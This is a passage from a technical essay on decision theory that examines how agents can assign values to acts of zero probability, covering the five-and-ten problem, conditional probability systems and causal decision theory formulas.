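A comment under Abram Demski's post *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives utilities for a similar case. Going left has utility 0, going right has utility −10, and a ray hit subtracts 1,000. Demski's reply sets the chance of a ray at one in a million and the chance that the agent goes right as a deliberate experiment at one in a billion. If every ray sends the agent right, rays cause 99.9% of right turns, and going right has a conditional expected utility of about −1,009 instead of −10.

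Left is the better path on either figure, so the mistake does no harm yet. If we add a toll of 50 to the left path and keep the chance of a deliberate experiment at one in a billion, an agent that expects to go left still values going right at −1,009, so it goes left and pays the toll. An agent that expects to go right attributes only about one right turn in a million to a ray, so it values going right at about −10 and goes right. Both agents' expectations are correct, and they face the same world with the same utilities, but the agent that goes left loses 40 more than it would by going right.

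Another commenter under the same post blames the agent's beliefs instead of EDT, arguing that an agent that is very confident of going left and then goes right had a bad model of itself. That is true of an agent that surprises itself, but the agent that pays the toll correctly predicts its own behaviour and correctly judges that its right turns would mostly come from rays.

Demski's post uses a betting argument to defend valuing acts by their conditional expectations. Suppose an agent treats rays as unrelated to its choice, and so values going right at −10. Before deciding, it gives a millionth of a unit of utility for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit. The bet is worth about two millionths. While deciding, the agent plans to go left, expects the bet to return nothing, and sells it back for a tenth of a millionth. It has lost 0.9 millionths whichever way it goes.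 Demski observes that such losses shrink in proportion to the act's probability, so a gap between the agent's value for an act and the act's conditional expectation becomes easier to tolerate as the act becomes rarer. His argument therefore gives the agent almost no reason to replace −10 with −1,009, and no reason at all if the act has probability zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

Low values can sustain themselves without any faults. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how hard it is to evaluate untaken acts. In this problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten.

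Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five. Taking the ten then has probability zero, so the agent can assign it any value without contradicting its probabilities. If it assigns 10, it takes the ten, and its certainty turns out to be false. If it assigns 0, it takes the five as it expected and never finds out that the ten would have paid more.

A person can hold an equally odd belief without harm. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five. Her belief assigns a low value to the worse act, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem assigns a low value to the better one.

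One might expect a more careful reasoner to notice the error. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent for which more reasoning causes it. The agent knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five I get x, and if I take ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds none, it takes the ten. No such proof ought to exist, since the ten really does pay more. But consider the sentence

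L: if I take five I get 5, and if I take ten I get 0.

Suppose L has a proof and the agent searches long enough to find it. The agent then takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of L is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half is also true, because in standard logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if L is provable, L is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out that argument too. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if L is provable, then L is true" can also prove L. A proof of L therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can prove that the ten pays nothing only because that proof leads it to take the five.

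They admit that the set-up is slightly rigged, since any proof this agent finds can only lead it to take the five. An agent that accepts any proof about what its acts lead to, and tries short proofs first, takes the ten, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But if an equivalent, harder-to-predict program determines the payoffs, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

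The same logic can make an untaken act look too good. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that checks possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first act it finds that provably leads to the outcome being checked. They apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Medium and Low would have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is provable, and the procedure may recommend Medium over High.

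That mistake can't persist when the procedure evaluates its own choices. If it could prove that it would not take some act, the act would appear to lead to the best outcome and the procedure would take it, contradicting the proof. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that, if the proof system is consistent, the procedure then picks the best act for which it can prove an outcome. So when an agent misjudges an act it doesn't take, acting on its estimate exposes the error if the estimate is too high, but not if it is too low.

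Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show how unclear the consequences of an untaken act can be, even when the agent only has to pick the larger of two sums of money. They don't present it as a forecast that intelligent machines will get stuck by predicting themselves.

### Letting the noise shrink to zero

A practical reply is that no real system is certain of what it will do, because its hardware can fail and its designers can always add some randomness. On this view, no act has a probability of exactly zero, and anyone who wants a value at zero can add a little noise to the agent's behaviour and calculate the value as the noise shrinks. Mathematicians find the slope of a curve similarly. The ratio of rise to run is 0/0 when the run is zero, but it approaches a definite number as the run shrinks.

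On a smooth curve, the slope comes out the same however the run shrinks. An act's value need not. In the choice-or-malfunction example, both g and m can shrink to zero in many ways:

| How the two probabilities shrink | Value approached |
|---|---|
| m = g², so malfunctions vanish faster | 10 |
| g = 99m | 8.9 |
| g = 21m | 5 |
| g = 10m | 0 |
| g = m | −45 |
| g = m², so ordinary choices vanish faster | −100 |

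Depending on how the noise shrinks, the limit can be any number between −100 and 10. More generally, when an act can come about in several ways, its value is the average of its values in each case, weighted by the cases' relative probabilities, so the limit can fall anywhere from the lowest of those values to the highest. If those values are all equal, the choice of noise makes no difference. In the level-crossing example, the back road is worth 7 whatever leads the program to take it, provided the cause has nothing to do with the trains.

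Someone advising the agent could insist that malfunctions vanish faster, which gives a limit of 10. That is a sensible choice, but it relies on already knowing that the agent would get 10 by choosing the alternative, so the limit provides no evidence for that value.

Doubts can play the part of noise as well. In one version of the five-and-ten problem, given in the wiki entry *5-and-10*, the agent knows that it optimises for money, and concludes that if it takes the five, then five must be more than ten. Suppose it has a doubt of one in 100 about whether it optimises, and a doubt of one in 10,000 about whether ten is more than five. Suppose also that an agent that fails to optimise takes the smaller bill. The agent can then take the five in two ways:

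It has failed to optimise, and ten is more: 0.01 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.01

It has optimised, and five is more: 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

Given that it takes the five, the agent is 99% confident that it has made a mistake. If we swap the sizes of the two doubts, it is instead 99% confident that five is more than ten and that taking the five was right. Making both doubts a million times smaller leaves these figures at about 99%. So however close the agent is to certainty about its own competence and about arithmetic, what it infers from taking the five still depends on which doubt is larger.

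Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a little uncertainty often fails to help. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reach the spurious conclusion when it reasons on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty can also make an expectation defined without making it reasonable, since an agent considering a different action should seldom have a hardware failure in mind. They then discuss deliberate exploration, in which the designer chooses the source of the noise. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack and holds that the right decision theory should make do with the natural amount of uncertainty. The cosmic-ray example counts against that view, because its natural uncertainty makes the best act look bad.

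A limit can also be open to dispute even when it is the same for every kind of noise. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" that has predicted which of two acts, red or blue, you will choose and rewards you only if you do as it predicted. The reward is 1 for red and 2 for blue, and you are certain that the demon has predicted correctly. However unlikely you are to choose blue, you are sure that if you do, the demon will have predicted it. Blue therefore has a conditional expected utility of 2 at every positive probability, and its limit at zero is 2.

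If you become certain that you will choose red, you are also certain that the demon predicted red, so choosing blue would not match the prediction. Savage's formula, which uses your unconditional probabilities for what the demon predicted, therefore values blue at 0, which differs from Jeffrey's limit. Skyrms considers deliberation that is coherent, meaning that no finite set of bets you consider fair would guarantee you a loss, and in which the probabilities of states given acts change without sudden jumps. He proves that no model of such deliberation makes Jeffrey's limits agree with Savage's values from every coherent starting point. In the demon's case, no choice of noise would make them agree, because Savage's formula holds the demon's prediction fixed when you consider choosing blue and Jeffrey's does not.

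## Defining conditional probability when the condition has probability zero

Taking a limit keeps Jeffrey's ratio and lets the act's probability shrink towards zero. The alternative is to stop treating the ratio as the definition of conditional probability, so that an agent can have probabilities given an act that don't come from dividing by the act's probability. Several theories allow this, and in each of them the student can be certain that she won't study and still put a value on studying, but her unconditional probabilities don't determine that value.

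### Hájek's case against the ratio

People said "it's likely that p, given q" long before anyone wrote a formula for it, so Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, treats the ratio as a theory about a familiar idea that could be wrong. He tests the theory on cases where the ratio is undefined but the conditional probability seems obvious. In one case, someone learns that a die landed on an odd number, so her probability for an even number falls to zero. Her probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, but the ratio is 0/0. In another, an infinitely fine dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each point has probability zero, yet if the dart hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the chance that it hit 1/4 is surely one half.

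Some philosophers reply that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Hájek answers that it would then be irrational to become certain of something by learning it, and that an omniscient being would be irrational for knowing which world is actual.

He concludes that the ratio constrains conditional probability. The conditional probability must equal the ratio when the ratio's two probabilities are sharply defined and the condition's probability is above zero. In other cases, it can have a value that the ratio does not determine. He recommends taking conditional probability as the basic notion and defining unconditional probability in terms of it.

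His examples carry over only partly to acts. As in the die example, the student's probability of studying, given that she studies, is 1. But she needs her probability of *passing* given that she studies, and logic doesn't determine that. The dart example depends on a symmetry between two points, and there is no such symmetry between passing and failing.

Another of Hájek's examples does involve an act. Given that he tosses a fair coin fairly, it lands heads with probability one half, even if you have no probability for his tossing it. He adds that the same holds if you are the one deciding whether to toss. The answer seems just as clear if you are certain that you never will, so there can be definite probabilities conditional on an act of probability zero. But it is clear because we are told that the coin is fair, and because "fairly" rules out odd ways of tossing it. Nobody tells the student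 her chance of passing, and "the agent takes the alternative" doesn't rule out malfunctions. Hájek says that his argument requires only that there are answers, whatever they are, but someone choosing between acts also needs to know what the answers are.

### Popper functions and Rényi's spaces

The most direct approach is to write down rules for conditional probability without mentioning ratios. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, credits the philosopher Karl Popper and the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the first formal treatments, and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi with essentially these three rules:

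P(U given U) = 1

P(V or W given U) = P(V given U) + P(W given U), if V and W cannot both be true

P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U), if V entails X and X entails U

A conditional probability space consists of a collection of propositions, a list of those that can serve as conditions, and a function that obeys the rules. In a Popper space, the list must also meet closure requirements. For example, if a proposition is on the list, so is everything it entails. The rules and these requirements don't guarantee that "I study" is on the list when its probability is zero, so whoever builds the model has to add it.

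Suppose the student is certain that she won't study, is currently 20% confident of passing, and would be 90% confident if she studied. The model includes the 90% directly as P(pass given study) = 0.9, so studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6, as before. To check the third rule, let V be "study and pass", X be "study" and U be the tautology. The rule becomes 0 = 0.9 × 0, which is true but would also be true with any other number in place of 0.9.

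The rules do restrict how beliefs about null propositions relate to one another. Suppose that if she studies, she is equally likely to study in the library or at home, and that her chance of passing is 95% in the library and 85% at home. Her chance of passing given that she studies must then be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.9. Studying in the library is worth 0.55, studying at home is worth −0.35, and studying is worth their average, 0.1. So an agent that gives an act probability zero can still compare more specific versions of it, which Jeffrey's ratio didn't allow.

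A Popper function can also express irrelevance when the condition has probability zero. For the delivery van, the product formula for independence became 0 = 0 once the back road had probability zero, so it didn't constrain P(blocked given back road). A Popper function can still specify that P(blocked given back road) = P(blocked) = 0.25, which gives the back road its value of 7.

Studying has no weight in the average, so "study or don't study" is worth −0.6, the same as not studying. This violates Bolker's averaging axiom, so anyone who gives values to null acts in this way must weaken that axiom.

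### Conditional probability systems

Game theorists need beliefs about moves they expect nobody to make, and the economist Roger Myerson used conditional probability systems to supply these beliefs. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) defines a version that lists one probability distribution for each event the agent might observe. The list is consistent if there is a sequence of ordinary distributions that each give all of those events positive probability, and whose conditional probabilities converge to the listed ones.

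For the student, the list contains her present beliefs and a distribution given that she studies, which assigns a 0.9 chance to passing. To show that the list is consistent, we can let her probability of studying be 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, always assigning nine tenths of it to "study and pass". Her probability of passing given that she studies is 0.9 at every step, so studying is again worth 0.1.

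This resembles adding noise to the agent's behaviour and taking the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. In that method the choice of noise determines the conditional probabilities, but here the modeller chooses them directly and uses the noise only to check them. A modeller who had listed 0.5 could have satisfied the same check by splitting the probability of studying evenly between passing and failing.

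### Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities

A lexicographic probability system is a sequence of probability distributions in order of importance. An agent compares options by their expected utilities under the first distribution and uses each later one only to break remaining ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters before their second. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) illustrates this with a die that might land on an edge. The first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die shows a one. Another pays one dollar if it shows a two or lands on any edge. If v is even slightly above 1, the agent prefers the first bet, and if v is below 1, it prefers the second. If v is exactly 1, the bets have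 equal expected utility under the first distribution, but the agent still prefers the second bet because it also pays on the edges, so no value of v makes the agent indifferent.

The student's first distribution covers only the cases in which she doesn't study, and it gives passing probability 0.2 and failing 0.8. Her second covers only the cases in which she studies, and it gives passing probability 0.9 and failing 0.1. To condition on an event, she drops every distribution that gives it probability zero and applies the ratio formula to the rest. When she conditions on studying, only the second distribution remains, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1.

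Halpern cites Hammond's result that, with finitely many possibilities, conditional probability spaces that allow every possible condition correspond to lexicographic systems whose distributions don't overlap. Systems whose distributions do overlap can represent preferences that no conditional probability space can. For example, if two states are equally likely under the first distribution and the second gives all its probability to one of them, the agent treats that state as very slightly more likely. It prefers a bet that pays 1 on that state to a bet that pays 1 on the other, but not to a bet that pays 1.001 on the other.

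The fourth approach keeps the ratio and changes the numbers. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Let the student's probability of studying be an infinitesimal ε, and her probability of studying and passing 0.9ε. Then

P(pass given study) = 0.9ε / ε = 0.9

and studying is worth 0.1 once more. "Study or don't study" is now worth −0.6 × (1 − ε) + 0.1 × ε = −0.6 + 0.7ε. That is slightly more than not studying is worth and less than studying is worth, as Bolker's averaging axiom requires. Bolker's theorem itself uses real numbers, so it doesn't automatically extend to this agent.

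Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal ε is. Mathematicians can prove that number systems with infinitesimals exist, but there are many such systems and no way to single one out. The objection matters little in the student's case, because ε cancels and only the 0.9 has to be specified. Infinitesimals also don't settle how to treat malfunctions. If ordinary choice and malfunction both have infinitesimal probabilities, the alternative's value still depends on the ratio of those probabilities, as it did when both shrank to zero.

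### The same probabilities with opposite rankings

A student who is certain that she won't study could have an optimistic or a pessimistic conditional probability system. Her chance of passing given that she studies is 90% in the optimistic system and 50% in the pessimistic one.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| P(study) | 0 | 0 |
| P(pass) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(pass given don't study) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
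| P(pass given study) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of not studying | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Value of studying | 0.1 | −3.5 |

The two systems agree on every unconditional probability, and therefore on every probability given an event of positive probability, since that is a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Yet studying ranks above not studying in the optimistic system and below it in the pessimistic one. If p is the chance of passing given that she studies, studying is worth 9p − 8, so it ranks higher whenever p is above about 0.82. Her unconditional probabilities are consistent with any p from 0 to 1, so studying could be worth anything from −8 to 1.

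The other theories leave the same freedom. One can change the second distribution in a lexicographic system from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, or replace 0.9ε with 0.5ε, without altering any probability that isn't zero or infinitesimal.

Siniscalchi gives an example in which the null events are facts about the world. A car manufacturer is virtually certain that neither battery nor fuel-cell cars are viable, so the viability of each has probability zero. Two systems of conditional beliefs share these unconditional probabilities. In the first, if either technology turned out to be viable, the other would certainly not be. In the second, fuel cells would have an even chance of being viable if batteries were, and batteries would certainly be viable if fuel cells were. The second system makes batteries twice as likely to be viable as fuel cells, although both probabilities are zero. If a subsidy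 covers the research and both technologies would be equally profitable, the manufacturer then prefers to research batteries. With the first system it can't rank the two projects, because some consistent sequences make batteries more likely to be viable and others make fuel cells more likely.

### Continuous actions

Suppose a controller sets the van's speed by drawing from a normal distribution with a mean of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h. Every range of speeds has positive probability, but every exact speed has probability zero. Under Jeffrey's restriction, no exact speed has a value, not even the one the controller draws.

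No other distribution can give every speed a positive probability. At most ten speeds can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Hájek uses this argument to show that, in any set of mutually exclusive propositions, those with positive probability can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A continuous range contains too many speeds to be numbered this way.

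Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms in 1933, dealt with such cases by defining conditional probabilities for a whole family of conditions together. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, explains the resulting object, a regular conditional distribution. For the controller, it assigns each speed a a probability distribution over states. If f is the density of the controller's speeds, then for every state S and every range of speeds G,

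P(S and speed in G) = ∫ P(S given a) f(a) da,

where the integral runs over G. The conditional probabilities for exact speeds must therefore add up to the right totals over ranges.

Suppose the expected utility of driving at speed a is

m(a) = 10 − (a − 63)².

Driving at 60 is worth 1 and driving at 63 is worth 10. The controller's expected utility is 10 − (3² + 0.5²) = 0.75. It almost never drives near 63, which is six standard deviations from its mean. The probability of a speed within 0.1 of 63 is about three in a billion, but it is positive, so Jeffrey's formula applies and gives that range a value between 9.99 and 10. As the range narrows around 63, its value approaches 10.

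Kolmogorov's condition doesn't force the value at 63 to be 10. If we change m(63) to −1,000 and keep m the same at every other speed, all the integrals stay the same, because a single speed contributes nothing to them. We could also change m(60), or the value at the speed the controller has just drawn. Rescorla notes that regular conditional distributions exist in virtually all scientific applications, but that in general infinitely many of them fit the same unconditional probabilities. He defends updating by them because it is the only method that protects an agent from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Since this leaves infinitely many rules, he suggests adding further constraints.

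A natural requirement is that the function be continuous. If two continuous functions differ at 63, they also differ throughout some small range around it. That range has positive probability, so they can't both give the right total over it. Requiring continuity therefore leaves only one possible value when a continuous version exists and every range around the action has positive probability. Both conditions hold under the normal distribution, so driving at 63 is worth 10.

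Continuity no longer determines the value at 63 if the controller redraws any speed outside the range from 58 to 62, which it does about once in 16,000 draws. The controller's behaviour hardly changes, but speeds around 63 now have probability zero. A continuous function that rises from 9 at 62 to 10 at 63 fits, and so does one that falls from 9 to −100. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the function behaves beyond 62.

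The continuity assumption can also be false. If the engine treats a command of exactly 63 as a code for an emergency stop, the value at 63 is out of line with the values at nearby commands. Nothing in the controller's unconditional probabilities indicates this.

A further difficulty is the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. If a point chosen uniformly at random on a sphere lies on a particular circle through both poles, the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on how we approach the circle. If we condition on a band of even width around the circle and shrink the band, the probability tends to 1/3, the share of the circle's length within those 30 degrees. If we instead use thin wedges between lines of longitude, which are widest at the equator and taper towards the poles, it tends to 1/2. Both calculations are correct, because in Kolmogorov's theory a condition of probability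 zero has conditional probabilities only as a member of a family of conditions, and the two calculations put the circle in different families. Requiring the conditional probabilities to vary continuously fixes a version within each family, but doesn't determine which family to use.

For the act of driving at 60 km/h, the paradox causes no trouble as long as the family consists of the other speeds. A thin band of speeds around 60 has the same width whatever the state of the road, whether we measure speed in km/h or on a logarithmic scale. The paradox does cause trouble for an act we describe by its relation to the world, such as driving at exactly the speed of the car in front. Suppose that car is equally likely to be doing 40 or 80 km/h, and our controller draws its speed uniformly from 30 to 90, independently of the other car. Matching the other car's speed has utility 10 at 40 and −2 at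 80. If we define matching as the limit of being within a fixed number of km/h of the other car's speed, the two cases remain equally likely and matching has expected utility 4. If we define it as the limit of being within a fixed percentage of that speed, the band at 80 is twice as wide as the band at 40, so the faster case has probability 2/3 and matching has expected utility 2.

### Axioms for conditional utility

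Some theorists include conditions in the objects an agent ranks, then prove that preferences obeying their axioms determine probabilities and utilities. Whether acts with probability zero get values depends on which conditions the theory allows.

In a survey of expected utility theories, Fishburn describes Duncan Luce and David Krantz's 1971 theory as one of conditional acts on "nonnull events". A conditional act assigns consequences only within a nonnull event. If "I study" is null, no conditional act is defined on it, so the theory doesn't cover that case.

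Fishburn's own conditional theory of 1973 assigns a utility to an act on the hypothesis that some event E is true. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, gives its main equation. If E₁, E₂ and so on divide up E, then

U(A given E) = Σ P(Eⱼ given E) × U(A given Eⱼ).

A null act can have a value here because the act and the hypothesis are separate. With the three states that put the student's problem in Savage's form, studying has a value of 0.1 with no special hypothesis, however unlikely she is to study. But this is Savage's kind of value. Jeffrey's value corresponds to the utility of studying on the hypothesis that she studies. That utility depends on P(Eⱼ given study), so it is still undefined when studying has probability zero.

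Joyce also objects to one of Fishburn's axioms, which implies that for any two events there is some act the agent would rather perform given the first than given the second. Suppose the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness. It is hard to think of an act the agent would rather perform given the asteroid.

Joyce's theorem covers acts with probability zero. He wants it to because someone who is sure to do A should still be able to say which of the rejected acts, B or C, would be better news. Jeffrey can compare the agent's values before and after she decides, but once she has decided, he can't use her current beliefs to compare B with C. Joyce replaces the ratio in Jeffrey's formula with a Popper function and keeps the rest.

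Because Bolker's theorem excludes null propositions, Joyce needs a new one. He starts with two rankings of propositions, each proposition considered under some supposition. One ranks them by how likely the agent thinks they are, and the other by how much she prefers them. The suppositions include all her available acts. Her beliefs and preferences under any one supposition must obey axioms like Bolker's, and supposing something must not change how much she wants a fully described outcome. Joyce proves from these and some further axioms that exactly one set of suppositional probabilities fits her rankings, along with a utility scale that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Extra axioms make the suppositions behave as evidential or causal theorists require.

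Comparisons across suppositions can determine a conditional probability when the ratio can't. Suppose the student judges that passing, supposing she studies, is as likely as a fair ten-sided die not landing on one, supposing she doesn't study. The die has a 0.9 chance of not landing on one, so P(pass given study) is 0.9. If she had judged passing to be as likely as the die landing on an even number, it would have been 0.5. The theorem gives a unique value because her judgment adds information that her unconditional probabilities don't contain. Joyce assumes that she can make every such comparison, though he thinks a finished theory should drop that assumption.

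He doesn't try to derive these likelihood judgments from preferences, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. This choice makes his theorem more plausible as an account of a reasoning agent but less useful to an observer who can see only what the agent does.

### Could behaviour reveal the missing values?

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser doesn't care what would happen in an event to which she gives probability zero. For example, the student might choose between two free tickets, both void unless she studies. The exam ticket pays a small prize if she passes, and the die ticket pays the same prize if a ten-sided die shows eight or less. If she values the tickets by their unconditional expected utility, both are worth zero because she gives studying probability zero. She is therefore indifferent between them, whether her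 chance of passing if she studies is 0.9 or 0.5.

Siniscalchi shows that a slightly different kind of agent would reveal more. This agent prefers one option to another if it eventually has the higher expected utility along every sequence of distributions consistent with her conditional beliefs. The optimistic student then strictly prefers the exam ticket, because 0.9 is above 0.8, and the pessimistic student strictly prefers the die ticket. By varying the winning numbers on the die, an observer could narrow down a student's conditional chance of passing. Siniscalchi proves that preferences satisfying his axioms determine a unique conditional probability system. One axiom requires the agent to have some strict preference about what happens in each event she might observe, even if she gives it probability zero. He calls such a probability-zero event implausible. The agent won't risk any loss,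 however small, for a prize that depends on an implausible event, but she will take the prize if she gives up nothing for it.

His theorem, like the one by Blume and colleagues, treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, so the null events are not the agent's own acts. To apply it to the student, we have to make "I study" one of the events, and then the tickets give her a reason to study. Spohn raised a similar objection to measuring act probabilities by bets. The objection is weaker here because we need to know only which ticket she chooses, and a small enough prize won't change her mind about studying unless she was nearly indifferent.

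An observer can also learn something without tickets by assuming that the student chooses the act with the highest conditional expected utility. If she still doesn't study, studying is worth at most −0.6 to her, so her conditional chance of passing is at most about 0.82. That rules out the optimistic system but allows any value for studying from −8 to −0.6. To find the exact value, the observer could add a bonus for studying and passing, and raise it until she switches. She would switch once the bonus passed 5.8 if her conditional chance of passing were 0.5, and once it passed 0.25 if that chance were 0.8. This method works only if the bonus doesn't change her beliefs about the exam, and it gives her a reason to take the act she had ruled out.

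Even the bound can fail for a trained policy. The bound assumes that the policy chooses by conditional expected utility, but a policy may never take an action just because training never reinforced it. The bonus may also fail, because a policy that doesn't receive the payoffs as input can't respond when someone changes them. Its choices would then be the same under the optimistic and the pessimistic system.

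## Replacing conditioning with causal reasoning

With a Popper function, a student who is certain she won't study can still assign a value to studying, but that value depends on what she would believe if she learned that she studies. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses her beliefs about what studying would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of outcomes in this theory depend on the option causally, not just as evidence. CDT's formulas don't divide by the act's probability, so they can give a value to an act the agent is certain not to perform. However, the formulas don't supply the causal information they require, and evidentialists deny that agents should choose by the resulting value.

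### Three formulas without the act's probability

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. They call a sentence of the form "if I were to do A, then S would happen" a counterfactual, and philosophers write it A □→ S. Their formula uses the probability of this counterfactual where Jeffrey uses P(S given A):

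U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S).

Suppose the student is certain that she won't study but keeps her earlier probabilities for the three possibilities: passing either way (0.2), passing only if she studies (0.7), and failing either way (0.1). Her probability for "if I were to study, I would pass" is then 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so studying is still worth 0.1.

David Lewis and Skyrms average over causal hypotheses instead. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula as

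U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, which specifies how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and V is value in Jeffrey's sense. The agent uses her unconditional probability for each K because her act doesn't influence which K is true. The student's three possibilities can serve as the Ks because each determines whether she would pass if she studied. The value of studying is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1.

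The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method based on structural equations, which Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, applies to choice. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its causes. The student's model could be

Study := f(Tiredness)

Pass := g(Study, Aptitude)

Utility := h(Study, Pass).

The sign := means that causation runs from right to left. Suppose f returns "no" at every level of tiredness the student might have, so P(study) is zero. To evaluate studying, we delete the equation for Study and write "yes" in its place in the other two. Aptitude keeps its probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the three kinds of student, and studying is again worth 0.1. The general formula is

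E(U(a)) = Σ P(ε) × U(a, ε),

where ε is a complete setting of the background factors and U(a, ε) is the utility that the equations produce at that setting once we fix the act at a. When Sjölander writes out the conditional expectation in the same notation, it has P(A = a) in the denominator. The formula for an intervention has no denominator.

Deleting the equation also removes the link between the act and its usual causes. Conditioning gave going right a value of about −1,009, because a right turn nearly always meant that a cosmic ray had hit the agent. If we set the agent's path to "right" by intervention, the chance of a ray stays at one in a million, and going right is worth −10 − 0.000001 × 1,000 = −10.001. Likewise, under intervention, the rare alternative that usually signals a malfunction is worth almost its full value of 10.

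In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls Lewis's remark that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", which Rabinowicz found too ecumenical. Gallow largely agrees with Lewis. He shows that the Gibbard-Harper and Lewis-Skyrms formulas give the same values if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce, and if each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. When there is no such fact, the two formulas can give different values.

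### Where the number comes from

The student's probabilities for what will actually happen contribute very little to the 0.1. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out an axiom that Gibbard and Harper accept: when A is true, A □→ S is true exactly if S is. It follows that

P(A □→ S) = P(A and S) + P(not A, and A □→ S).

The student's ordinary probabilities determine P(A and S) but not the other term, which is the probability that she doesn't study but would have passed if she had. That term could be anything from zero to P(not A). If her chance of passing given that she studies stays at 0.9 whenever it is defined, the limits are as follows.

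| P(study) | P(study □→ pass) | Value of studying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 to 0.901 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.94 | −3.14 to 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 to 0.999 | −7.92 to 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | −8 to 1 |

Her expectations about what will happen nearly determine the value when she is almost sure to study, but do not constrain it at all when she is certain not to study, as was the case for a Popper function.

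A structural model has the same freedom. The function g must specify what happens when Study is "yes", even though f never produces that value. Suppose we change g so that the students who would have passed only by studying now fail either way. The value of studying falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−8) = −6.2, but the probability of every event that might actually occur does not change. In the Lewis-Skyrms formula, the corresponding change is to the utility of studying together with K.

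Causal models have an advantage over a bare stipulation, because an equation describes a mechanism that may also operate in other cases. If g applies to the student's classmates and some of them study, their results are evidence of how she would do. This still assumes that the same equation applies to her, and classmates who study may differ from her in ways the model leaves out.

Counterfactuals also need the right interpretation. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about sleeping eight hours. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight, and someone who knows him could truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This reading infers an earlier cause from a later act. If we read "if the agent went right" the same way, we infer that a ray hit it, and going right is again worth about −1,010. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper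 to stipulate the reading their theory needs. According to Gallow, Skyrms's counterfactuals explicitly hold fixed everything the choice doesn't causally influence. Either way, someone must judge that the agent's choice doesn't influence cosmic rays before the formula can give −10.

### Counterfactuals with no definite truth value

Sometimes there may be no fact about what would have happened. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a bet for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 if the coin landed heads and $100 if it landed tails. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. Both therefore have probability zero, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the bet a value of zero. That is no worse than declining, so the theory permits you to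 pay $100 for a chance of winning $1.

Gibbard and Harper avoid this by assuming conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and S, either S would happen if A did, or S would fail to happen if A did. Fusco explains that this assumption is awkward for a fair coin, because a world in which it lands heads seems no closer to the actual world than one in which it lands tails, yet the principle requires one of them to be closer. Lewis considered this objection decisive, but Gallow reports that Brian Hedden, who defends Gibbard and Harper's formula, is attracted to the view that facts about what would happen are always determinate.

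Lewis's solution uses counterfactuals about chances. "If you took the bet, the coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads" can be true even if there is no fact about how it would land. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so it is rational to decline it.

But a hypothesis that specifies only chances leaves the outcome uncertain, so V(A and K) has to average over outcomes. Lewis defines it as

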